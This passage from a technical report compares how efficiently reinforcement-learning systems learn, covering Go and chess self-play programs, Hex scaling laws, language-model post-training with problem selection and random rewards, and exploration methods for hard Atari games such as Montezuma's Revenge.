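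| Program | Hardware | Duration | Total | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, longest run | GPUs for training | 40 days | – | Far stronger than the original AlphaGo |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for training | 34 hours | About 19 TPU-years | Beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years | Lost to KataGo |
| KataGo | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years | Won 60% to 64% of games against ELF |

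The 40-day figure comes from *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). Wu gives 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero, based on the 2018 version of DeepMind's paper. The 34 hours of training reported in the 2017 version come to about 19 TPU-years.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with one-eighth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown count one year between the programs, which means efficiency doubled every 4 months, compared with every 16 months in their estimate for image recognition. But both programs first appeared in 2017, so the interval is debatable. They also warn that the Go figure reflects one group's work over a short period and shouldn't be treated as a field-wide trend. In addition, DeepMind's published match used a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so it doesn't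 show that AlphaZero equalled the version trained for 40 days.

The comparison between KataGo and ELF is much closer to like-for-like. Both programs used the same model of GPU, ended with networks of the same size, and played each other directly. KataGo won three 400-game matches, one with equal numbers of simulations and two with equal time. Wu also compared the programs by counting network evaluations in self-play, weighted by network size, and again found a factor of about 50. This method removes most differences in hardware and engineering, though he had to estimate ELF's count from its average game length and its 1,600 simulations per move.

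Wu also compares KataGo with Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers trained over several years, and finds that KataGo learned about 10 times as efficiently. This comparison is rougher because Leela Zero's network was twice as deep, its early training had bugs, and it used some data from ELF.

Multiplying the factors of 8 and 50 does not show that Go came to need 400 times less compute, because ELF and AlphaZero ran on different chips and ELF may have been the less efficient of the two. ELF's developers were reproducing AlphaZero, so they probably had little reason to look for settings that used less compute. Like DQN in the Atari record, ELF is a baseline that nobody had optimised for efficiency.

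### Where KataGo's savings came from

Wu removed KataGo's techniques one at a time in training runs of about two days. Each factor below is how many times as much training the reduced version needed to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Factor | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised search length | 1.37 | No |
| Forced simulations with target pruning | 1.25 | No |
| Global pooling | 1.60 | No |
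| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | No |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 | The targets are, the idea isn't |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1.55 | Yes |

Randomised search length addresses a conflict between the network's two tasks. Each game supplies only one result for the value prediction, so learning to predict values takes many quick games. Learning the policy takes long searches, because a short search rarely picks a different move from the network's first choice. KataGo therefore searches a random quarter of positions fully, at first with 600 simulations, and the rest with 100. It trains only on the fully searched positions. The average is 225 simulations per move, so the same compute produces 2.7 times as many games as searching every move fully. Each training position takes 900 simulations instead of 600, but the extra game results more than make up for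 that. In Wu's tests, the method beat fixed searches of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 simulations.

Forced simulations help the search discover good moves that the policy underrates. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy before searching, but a good move can look bad after one simulation and never get another. KataGo guarantees each move that it tries at least

√(2 × policy probability × total simulations)

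simulations. With 600 simulations, a move with a 2% probability gets about five. Most of these moves really are bad, and the network would learn to play them if they stayed in the target. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced simulations before training, unless the search found the move to be good.

Global pooling changes the network itself by adding averages and maximums over the whole board to the inputs of the standard layers, which process only small neighbourhoods. This helps in Go because tactics such as ko fights link distant areas of the board. Wu expects the same change to help in other games, because strong players simplify the position when they are ahead and complicate it when they are behind.

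The auxiliary targets give the network more to learn from each game. One target is the opponent's next move, which takes almost no extra compute to predict. The others are the final score and the owner of each point on the board at the end of the game. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction has a large error in that corner. Wu suggests predicting the parts of an outcome whenever the outcome is a sum or combination of them.

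The six factors multiply to 9.1. The four fully general techniques contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that use knowledge of Go contribute a factor of 2.6. Counting ownership and score prediction as general raises the general factor to 5.9. Multiplying assumes that the gains are independent, which Wu didn't test. He suspects that the product is too low, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

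That leaves a factor of about 5.5 between 9.1 and 50. Shorter searches probably explain some of it, since KataGo averaged at most about 400 simulations per move and ELF used 1,600. KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved. The largest needed about 24 times as much compute per evaluation as the smallest, and KataGo was already superhuman before the largest took over. Using the largest network throughout would have increased self-play compute by roughly 70%, judging by the number of training positions each network generated and assuming the same number of games. Wu attributes part of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

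### Learning from a few simulations

With very few simulations, AlphaZero's training target may be no better than the policy it is supposed to improve. Go has up to 362 possible moves, and if the search runs only two simulations, the visit shares used as the target mostly reflect which moves the policy already favoured.

Gumbel MuZero, which Danihelka and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes both the search and the target. *MiniZero* (2023) describes how it chooses a move:

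1. Add a random number G(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the network's raw score for each move, and keep the k moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing k different moves according to the policy.
2. Divide the simulations among these candidates, dropping the weaker ones in stages.
3. Play the candidate with the highest G(a) + raw score + σ(q(a)), where q(a) is the value found by the search and σ is a function that rises with q.

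The move with the highest total in the first step is an ordinary draw from the policy. Another candidate can replace it in the last step only if its value is higher. If the values are accurate, the chosen move is therefore at least as good, on average, as the policy's own choice. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) points out that AlphaZero has no such guarantee when it runs few simulations.

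The training target uses the values too. Moves the search tried get the values it found, and the rest get an estimate from the value network, so a few simulations can still adjust the whole policy. The same changes work for AlphaZero. *Pgx* (2023) trained this version on five games with 32 simulations per move instead of AlphaZero's 800. That cuts the compute per move by a factor of 25, but the total saving depends on how many more games the program needs.

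### Self-play chess for $43

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program from random weights on eight consumer GPUs in 2.5 days. Renting the machine for the final run cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led to it. The program ran roughly 100 billion simulations and played 3.25 million games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero's chess training.

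The finished program had a rating of 1,658 when it played without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. These ratings come from games against the chess program Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move, 200,000 at most. AlphaZero's opponent, an older version of Stockfish, examined 70 million positions a second and had a minute for each move. Braun's result therefore shows that self-play can now produce a strong chess program with little compute, but it doesn't show how much less compute a program now needs to match AlphaZero.

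Much of the program's design aimed to speed up network evaluation. It collected positions from hundreds of simultaneous games into large batches and did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Compared with 16-bit arithmetic, this made the network 14% faster at its smaller size and 39% faster at its larger one. Like KataGo, the program started with a small network and trained on each position about four times. In short tests, using each position up to eight times gave similar strength.

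Several plausible savings failed:

- KataGo's mixture of quick and full searches didn't carry over. Chess games are shorter and their results clearer, so extra games were worth less. Quick searches took 43% of the search effort, on positions that the program then left out of its main training data.
- A learned predictor gave more simulations to positions where they should change the choice of move most. The resulting targets agreed better with very deep searches, but the program trained on them was 60 to 100 rating points weaker.
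- Stopping searches early removed about 14% of the simulations but made each training cycle only about 3% faster, because self-play and training already overlapped. It had no clear effect on strength.
- Sharing results between positions reached by different move orders avoided less than 0.2% of evaluations and made the search about 8% slower. Storing network outputs for repeated positions also saved too little to be worthwhile.

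Braun had earlier tried to save compute by searching the ends of very long games only briefly and leaving them out of training. The program then had trouble winning from good positions, so up to 32% of games reached the move limit without a result. The quick searches supplied results for those games, but these were often wrong, and training on them made the next network even worse at finishing games.

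Braun is cautious about which parts of the design mattered. Most of the component tests used a single run or a short continuation, so they can't show how much each choice contributed to final playing strength. They are better evidence that a technique can improve an intermediate measure, such as agreement with deeper search, without producing a stronger player.

### Hex and the exchange rate between training and search

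Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex to measure how playing strength depends on compute. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and the game gets harder as the board grows. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. Training them all took about 500 GPU-hours.

Between random and perfect play, the best strength achievable with a given amount of training compute rose smoothly, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling compute therefore adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well, and did so better as Jones included more board sizes. A developer could use such a curve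 to convert a gain in strength into an equivalent saving in compute, which isn't possible from a benchmark score alone.

Jones also varied the amount of search during play on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in search compute at the same strength, until the search was down to a single position. For example, if a program took 100 GPU-hours to train and one GPU-second to choose a move, training it for 1,000 GPU-hours would cut each move to about 0.07 GPU-seconds. The savings would exceed the extra training compute after about 3.5 million moves. More training therefore reduces total compute only if the program will play enough moves.

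The Hex exchange rate implies that each doubling of search adds about 128 Elo points. In chess, Braun measured about 81 points per doubling for moderate searches, but only 137 points in total for the last tenfold increase, to 100,000 simulations. The exchange rate therefore varies with the game and the amount of search, and Jones's figure may not hold far beyond the small boards and short searches he tested.

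### Which savings carry over to language models

Faster network evaluation carries over most directly to language-model training, since it reduces the compute needed for each sample without changing the learning algorithm. But it can also introduce errors. A fault in the software that prepared Braun's network for fast evaluation made its move probabilities differ greatly from those of the trained network, although the software reported success. Language-model developers have to control a similar mismatch between their generators and trainers.

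KataGo's ownership targets show where a game was won or lost, much as critiques of particular steps or rewards for passing individual tests show where a language model's attempt went wrong. Growing the network during training has no obvious counterpart, because language-model reinforcement learning starts with a large pretrained model. Shorter searches have no exact counterpart either. AlphaZero can choose a move after 32 simulations instead of 800, but a language model usually has to finish its answer before an automatic check can reward it.

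Language-model training can, however, generate more answers for some problems than for others. The simplest way is DAPO's dynamic sampling, which keeps only problems that have both correct and incorrect answers. GPS, introduced in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids generating most of the answers that dynamic sampling would discard. It trains a small model on the results so far to predict how often the language model will solve each problem, then chooses problems with a predicted success rate near 50% while keeping the selection varied.

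GPS matched or beat dynamic sampling with up to 69% fewer rollouts. Compared with choosing problems at random, it reached the same performance in 1.4 to 2 times fewer training steps. The savings in time are less clear:

| Method, mathematics | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% in 16 hours | 65.5% in 40 hours |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% in 30 hours | 67.0% in 77 hours |
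| GPS | 56.5% in 16 hours | 67.4% in 49 hours |

The percentages are average accuracy on five benchmarks. GPS took much less time than dynamic sampling, but its full run took no less time than random choice for the small model and 9 hours more for the large one. Qu and colleagues attribute the extra time to longer answers. If every step took longer by the same proportion, GPS would still match random choice on the large model in at least 1.14 times less time, assuming the lower end of the reported range applies to that model.

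During training, GPS decides which problems get attempts, but every chosen problem gets the same number. Qu and colleagues varied the number only after training, when the model had several tries at each test problem. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the probability that attempt k + 1 is the first to succeed is

(1 − p)ᵏ × p

If each attempt has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a fifth attempt raises the overall chance of solving it by 3.1 percentage points. The gain is 6.6 points if each attempt has a 10% chance, and about 1 point if it has a 1% chance. Extra attempts help most on problems that are hard but within reach. Allocating attempts by predicted difficulty reduced the compute needed by up to 36% without lowering performance, though the predictions became less reliable on problems unlike those in training.

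## Pretrained knowledge versus learning from scratch

An Atari agent starts with random weights, so it has to learn to recognize the ball in Breakout from raw screen images before it can learn to hit it. Much of the progress in sample efficiency came from shortening this stage. A language model learns the equivalent basics during pretraining, before it receives its first reward. The rates of improvement seen in games may therefore be too high for language models, because pretraining already provides this gain. But they may also be too low, because they don't include the effect of better pretrained models, which could make reinforcement learning more efficient without any change to the algorithm.

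### How much of the progress was in learning to see

Continuous control allows a rough estimate, since agents can learn from either states or camera images. Dorner's average doubling time was 11 months from states but 5 months from pixels, where better vision adds to better control. Counting in doublings per month, vision's share of the progress from pixels is

(1/5 − 1/11) / (1/5) = 55%

By this estimate, slightly more than half of the gain came from learning to interpret pixels. The two averages cover different tasks and years, and many of the pixel papers were specifically about improving sample efficiency, so the true share could be well above or below half.

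The scores of SAC, the standard off-policy agent for control, show how large the handicap was. The table gives average scores across six Control Suite tasks, calculated from per-task scores in two 2020 papers.

| Paper and agent | Input | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURL paper: SAC | Pixels | 216 | 216 |
| CURL paper: CURL | Pixels | 560 | 846 |
| CURL paper: SAC | States | 774 | 902 |
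| DrQ paper: DrQ | Pixels | 688 | 882 |
| DrQ paper: SAC | States | 699 | 915 |

Plain SAC trained on images seems not to have improved after 100,000 steps. CURL, which adds a second training task to SAC, closed 62% of the gap to state-based learning at the smaller budget and 92% at the larger one. DrQ closed nearly all of the gap at both budgets, but its paper reports lower state-based scores at 100,000 steps than the CURL paper does. On Cheetah Run, for instance, state-based SAC scores 228 in the DrQ paper and 616 in the CURL paper.

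### Augmentation, contrast and self-prediction

DrQ is the simplest of these methods. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, add a border of 4 pixels around each stored image and cut out a random piece of the original size. The picture moves by up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 81 versions of it. A small shift doesn't change what the best action is worth, so the network should predict the same value for all of them. DrQ also averages its targets over K shifted copies of the next image:

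target = r + γ × (1/K) × Σ Q(shifted copy of s′, a′)

The shifts counter overfitting. When Kostrikov and colleagues enlarged SAC's image network from 220,000 to 2.4 million weights, performance fell without the shifts but stayed about the same with them. Extra updates on each step also worsened overfitting on some tasks without the shifts, but improved sample efficiency with them. Augmentation therefore helped make the high replay ratios of later agents possible, and it added almost no computation.

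On Atari 100k, augmentation raised the median score of Kostrikov and colleagues' base agent from 5.8% to 26.8%. But Korkmaz's results for dueling DQN suggest that much of this gain was due to a weak baseline.

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, used contrastive learning. CURL takes two random crops of each image and trains the network to recognise which crops belong together. If q represents one crop and k⁺ its partner, training raises the probability

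exp(similarity of q and k⁺) / Σ exp(similarity of q and k)

where the sum covers the partner and the crops of every other image in the batch. Suppose the similarity is 3 for the true partner and 1 and 0 for two others. The probability is then 20.1 / 23.8 = 84%. To raise it further, the network has to represent what distinguishes one situation from another, and it can learn this without any reward.

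CURL's large gains in control didn't carry over to Atari, where its median score was 17.5%, compared with 16.1% for the version of Rainbow it was built on. An earlier figure of 24.8%, which Kostrikov and colleagues quote, came from 3 training runs instead of 20 and a slightly different base agent. Later experiments suggested that most of CURL's benefit came from cropping the images rather than from the contrastive task, according to *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020).

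Schwarzer and colleagues' own agent, SPR, learns to predict the consequences of its actions. It encodes the current image as a 64 × 7 × 7 grid of numbers, predicts how this encoding will change over the next five actions, and compares each prediction with the encoding of the image that followed. A network could make this task trivial by encoding every image identically, so to guard against this, SPR doesn't train the target encodings directly. SPR roughly matched DrQ without augmentation, and its median score rose to 41.5% with augmentation. EfficientZero's consistency loss also compares predicted encodings with those of the images that followed.

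### What pretraining has already supplied

Language models get this kind of training before reinforcement learning starts. Predicting the next token is a self-supervised task, like SPR's, but it uses vastly more data. Yang and colleagues say it gives models rich representations and broad knowledge of the world. A prompt is also easier to use than a screen image because it already consists of meaningful units.

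A direct counterpart of DrQ would reword each problem and train the model to treat all the versions alike. A pretrained model usually recognises paraphrases already, so this would help much less, and a careless rewording can change the answer. Agents that read screenshots may benefit more from image methods, although they also usually start from networks trained on images.

Some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning's efficiency depends on pretraining comes from models with too little of it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining. Early versions barely improved in 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic problems, even when only correct answers earned a reward, while later versions improved substantially. Reinforcement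 learning at this scale evidently doesn't make up for missing pretraining.

### Human games and earlier agents

Most game agents had no such start, but a few did. AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves before it played against itself, while AlphaGo Zero started from random play. For the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only on human games. That network predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. Imitation saved less than a day of very large-scale self-play, and on its own it had a lower ceiling. A program that begins with imitation and continues with self-play may not have that ceiling. AlphaStar was trained this way and improved well beyond the level it had reached by imitation.

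Prior knowledge saves the most training where random play almost never earns a reward. For Video PreTraining (2022), OpenAI used about 2,000 hours of recorded play to train a model that infers a player's key presses and mouse movements from video. The researchers used this model to label some 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained an agent to imitate them. After reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. The same reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward, so the saving can't be expressed as a ratio. The videos sped up learning but weren't necessary, since DreamerV3 later collected diamonds without human examples.

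An earlier agent can also serve as the starting point. OpenAI Five kept its learned weights through about twenty major changes to the game and the network. Its developers estimated that starting again each time would have taken 40 months instead of 10. But an agent they later trained from scratch was far stronger and used only a fifth of the computation. Reusing weights probably left the original agent with habits that further training didn't remove.

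### Training on very few problems

A pretrained model can improve by training on very few problems. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a single problem, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Learning to present answers in the expected format accounted for all but 8.6 points of this gain. The model answered the training problem repeatedly, so the experiment reduced the number of problems needed but not the number of rollouts.

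Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition more systematically. They kept the total amount of training fixed for a 7-billion-parameter model and varied how many times each problem was used, with the model generating new answers each time. Using each problem up to 25 times made almost no difference, so about 2,000 problems were nearly as effective as 50,000 used once each. At 100 repetitions the model clearly overfitted.

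### Larger and better base models

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems. The share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, L, fell with the amount of training data D according to

log L = −k × log D + constant, where k = k_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here N is the model's size. A larger k means that each doubling of data removes a larger share of the remaining errors. For the base models, one of the paper's fits gives k_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion. The last column below shows how much more data a model needs to cut its error rate by a tenth, calculated from these values.

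| Model size | Final accuracy | k | Data needed for 10% fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 0.028 | 44 times as much |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 0.051 | 7.9 times |
| 14 billion | 45.0% | 0.074 | 4.2 times |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 0.099 | 2.9 times |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 0.116 | 2.5 times |

Larger models clearly learn more per sample, but the advantage levels off. Going from 32 to 72 billion parameters reduces the extra data needed for the same proportional improvement only from 1.9 to 1.5 times the original amount, while each token takes 2.25 times as much computation. With equal computation, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early in training. Among models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger model generally did better with equal computation too. This was mainly because it started from a better point, as its data savings did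 not offset the added computation per token. The 32-billion-parameter model needs 3.6 times less extra data than the 7-billion-parameter one for the same proportional improvement, but 4.6 times as much computation per token.

The benefit was also narrow. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics benchmarks but barely helped with programming or science, and it made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. All of these models come from one family, so k may differ in other families.

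Mao and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of pretraining quality from that of size. Two of their OLMo checkpoints had 3.5% accuracy before reinforcement learning. After identical training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A model's score before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to how many samples it will need.

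The largest change came at the start of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, more task-focused text. This stage can take little compute. The first checkpoint from it had been trained on 5 billion more tokens, on top of 3,896 billion. That equals 500,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, and DeepSeek generated about 5.3 million answers for R1-Zero. However, the mid-training text may have taught the model the kind of problem Mao and colleagues tested it on, so the effect on unrelated tasks could be much smaller.

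### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to whether their answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

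Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, which can favour whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in the style of computer code, which suits many of the problems.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, the presence of the test problems in the pretraining data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

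*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation because clipping's effect is too small. It argues that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. The paper reports gains outside the Qwen family and says its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

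Mao and colleagues' later experiments suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation, because the arithmetic problems were newly generated. They also tested the argument about wrong answers by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining stage and the other from just after mid-training began.

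| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model already has abilities it rarely uses, and that random updates sometimes make it use them more. In another experiment that supports this, they replaced the question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

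The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs, and the run that reached 80% came from a group whose average gain was only 4.5 points. Because the rewards are random, researchers can identify the good run only by checking its answers against the correct ones afterwards. The effect's unreliability may also partly explain why Shao and colleagues found little improvement in OLMo-2.

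A rise in score can greatly overstate what a model has learned from its rewards, and therefore how sample-efficient its training was. If random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain on MATH-500, a new algorithm can look efficient on that benchmark merely by bringing out Qwen's existing behaviors sooner. Whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base abilities is a separate question.

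### Spent gains or better starting points

If the easy gains have already been made, progress with a fixed base model should be slower than progress on games suggests. In control tasks, removing the estimated share of progress that came from vision lengthens the doubling time from 5 months to 11. New algorithms should then need only modestly fewer samples than a well-tuned baseline, and this advantage should shrink further on unfamiliar problems, where better formatting and remembered answers don't help. One weakness of this argument is that state-based agents also had no vision problem to solve, and their sample efficiency still doubled every 11 months on average.

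If better base models drive progress, an unchanged algorithm should need fewer rollouts with each new model to reach the same score. Improvement should come in jumps when developers release new models, and it should continue even if research on reinforcement learning stalls. The OLMo and Qwen results support this forecast more directly than the game results support any forecast about algorithms. But pretraining costs money, and a larger model uses more computation for every answer. The Qwen results also suggest that size alone will help less and less, which makes better pretraining data the more promising source of improvement.

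The two predictions are compatible because they concern different quantities. Dorner's doubling times mostly compare agents that started from nothing, so they don't account for better starting models. Comparing successive language model releases would combine the effects of better algorithms and better starting models, and could make algorithms appear to improve quickly when most of the gain came from pretraining. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run old and new algorithms on the same base model, then run one algorithm on old and new base models. In each case, they would count the rollouts needed to reach a fixed score on problems written after all the models were trained.

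## Exploration in hard games and in language-model training

An agent can learn from a reward only if it sometimes receives one. In most Atari games, random play soon earns a few points, but in some, the first points come only after a long series of correct actions. Most of the agents described so far do badly in these games. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers solved them, first with enormous amounts of play and then with far less. Language-model training has the same difficulty with problems the model never solves, and researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can overcome it.

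### Why random play fails in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a pyramid of rooms full of traps, 24 of them on the first level. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The first points come from a key in the opening room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching it as a product:

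P(key) = P(down ladder 1) × P(down rope) × P(down ladder 2) × P(jump over skull) × P(up ladder 3)

Suppose random play passes each obstacle one time in five. It then passes all five obstacles in one attempt out of 3,125. If an attempt lasts 160 steps, random play reaches the key once every 500,000 steps, which is about the rate Salimans and Chen give. A reward behind ten such obstacles would take 1.6 billion steps to find, or 31 times DQN's budget.

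Random play would reach the first key about 100 times in DQN's 50 million steps, so finding it is only part of the difficulty. The agent also has to learn from those few successes and then find rewards much further away.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar situations

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus for visiting situations it has rarely seen, for example in proportion to 1/√N after N visits. But a screen hardly ever repeats exactly, so N is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a pseudo-count. They used a model that estimates the probability of each screen from those seen so far. If this probability is ρ before the agent sees the screen and ρ′ just afterwards, the pseudo-count is

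N̂ = ρ × (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Seeing a familiar screen once more hardly changes its estimated probability. If the estimate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count N̂ is about 10, and if it rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. The exploration bonus was 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01), which gives 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.016 at a count of 10 and 0.005 at 99. The agent could reliably get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

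Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty by prediction error instead. Random network distillation (RND) uses a network f with random weights that never change, which turns each screen x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is its squared error:

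bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

f̂'s prediction error is small for familiar screens and larger for new ones. The numbers it predicts are arbitrary, but they depend only on the screen, so f̂ can learn them. Earlier methods had rewarded agents for failing to predict what would happen next, and such an agent can get stuck on anything random, like a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw this happen with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. An agent of the older kind kept moving between two rooms because it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the door.

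After about 2 billion frames, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for the older kind of bonus and 2,497 for PPO with no bonus. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely completed the level. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door. The last room is behind two doors, so an agent must save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately. RND's bonus was too small to make that worthwhile. In Pitfall!, another game with distant rewards, RND found no positive reward.

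### Go-Explore's return-then-explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, trace such failures to two causes. An agent can lose track of promising places it has already reached, and the random actions it uses to explore can stop it from getting back to them. Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image, so that similar screens fall into one "cell", and keeps an archive of the best route found to each cell.
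2. It picks a promising cell and returns there directly by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. It takes random actions from that point and adds any new cells or better routes to the archive.
4. Once it has found good routes, it trains a neural network on them so that the agent can also cope with sticky actions.

The last step adapts Salimans and Chen's method, which places the agent just before the end of a recorded game and moves the starting point back whenever the agent succeeds often enough. They illustrate how this reduces exploration with a walk of N steps in which one of two actions is fatal at every step. Random play needs around 2ᴺ steps to reach the end, while working backwards needs around N². For N = 20, that is about a million steps compared with 400.

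| Method | Year | Frames | Score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | 0 |
| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | 100 million | 6,600 (best run) |
| RND | 2018 | 2 billion | 8,152 |
| Restarts from one human demonstration | 2018 | 50 billion | 74,500 (10,000 with sticky actions) |
| Go-Explore | 2020 | – | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 2020 | – | 1,731,645 |
| Human tester | – | – | 4,753 |

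In the version of Go-Explore that uses game knowledge, a cell records the agent's room, position, level and keys. This version's average score in Montezuma's Revenge is higher than the human world record of 1.2 million. Go-Explore also scored 6,954 in Pitfall!, slightly more than the human tester. Earlier agents had scored no points in that game under the same rules.

Irpan (2018), in *go explore*, objected that Go-Explore depends on a game that is fully deterministic or can start from any saved state. That matters for real robots, although Ecoffet and colleagues reply that developers usually train robots in simulators. They tested Go-Explore on a simulated arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, and it reliably found solutions in about 20 million frames. PPO and an agent with a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore both received no reward in a billion frames.

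### Agent57 and MEME

Agent57 needed no saved states. It builds on the agent in Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues' *Never Give Up* (2020), which combines two kinds of novelty. RND's bonus fades over the whole of training, but an agent often has to cross familiar rooms again to reach new ones. Never Give Up therefore adds an episodic bonus, which compares the current situation with a memory of the same game and starts afresh in the next one. The comparison emphasises things the agent can control. The total bonus is

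bonus = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

where α is novelty over the whole of training, measured by RND. An episodic bonus of 0.4 stays at 0.4 in a familiar room, becomes 1.2 when α is 3, and can't exceed 2. The agent learns 32 policies together, each of which gives the bonus a different weight relative to the game's own reward.

Never Give Up beat the human tester in 51 of the 57 games. MuZero also beat the tester in 51, but failed in a different set. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made three main changes to Never Give Up. It used separate networks to estimate the value of game rewards and exploration bonuses, added a controller that learns which of the 32 policies currently scores highest, and trained the agent's memory on longer sequences. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the tester in all 57 games.

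Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of a run, when the agent learns how much time it lost by missing gates. Agent57 needed a discount factor of 0.9999 for this game, which extends the planning horizon to about 10,000 steps and makes the returns very noisy.

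*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that passed the human tester in every game within 390 million frames. The factor of 200 comes from comparing the number of frames MEME and Agent57 each needed on their slowest game. Across individual games, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average, with a median of 35 and a range from 9 in Road Runner to 721 in Skiing.

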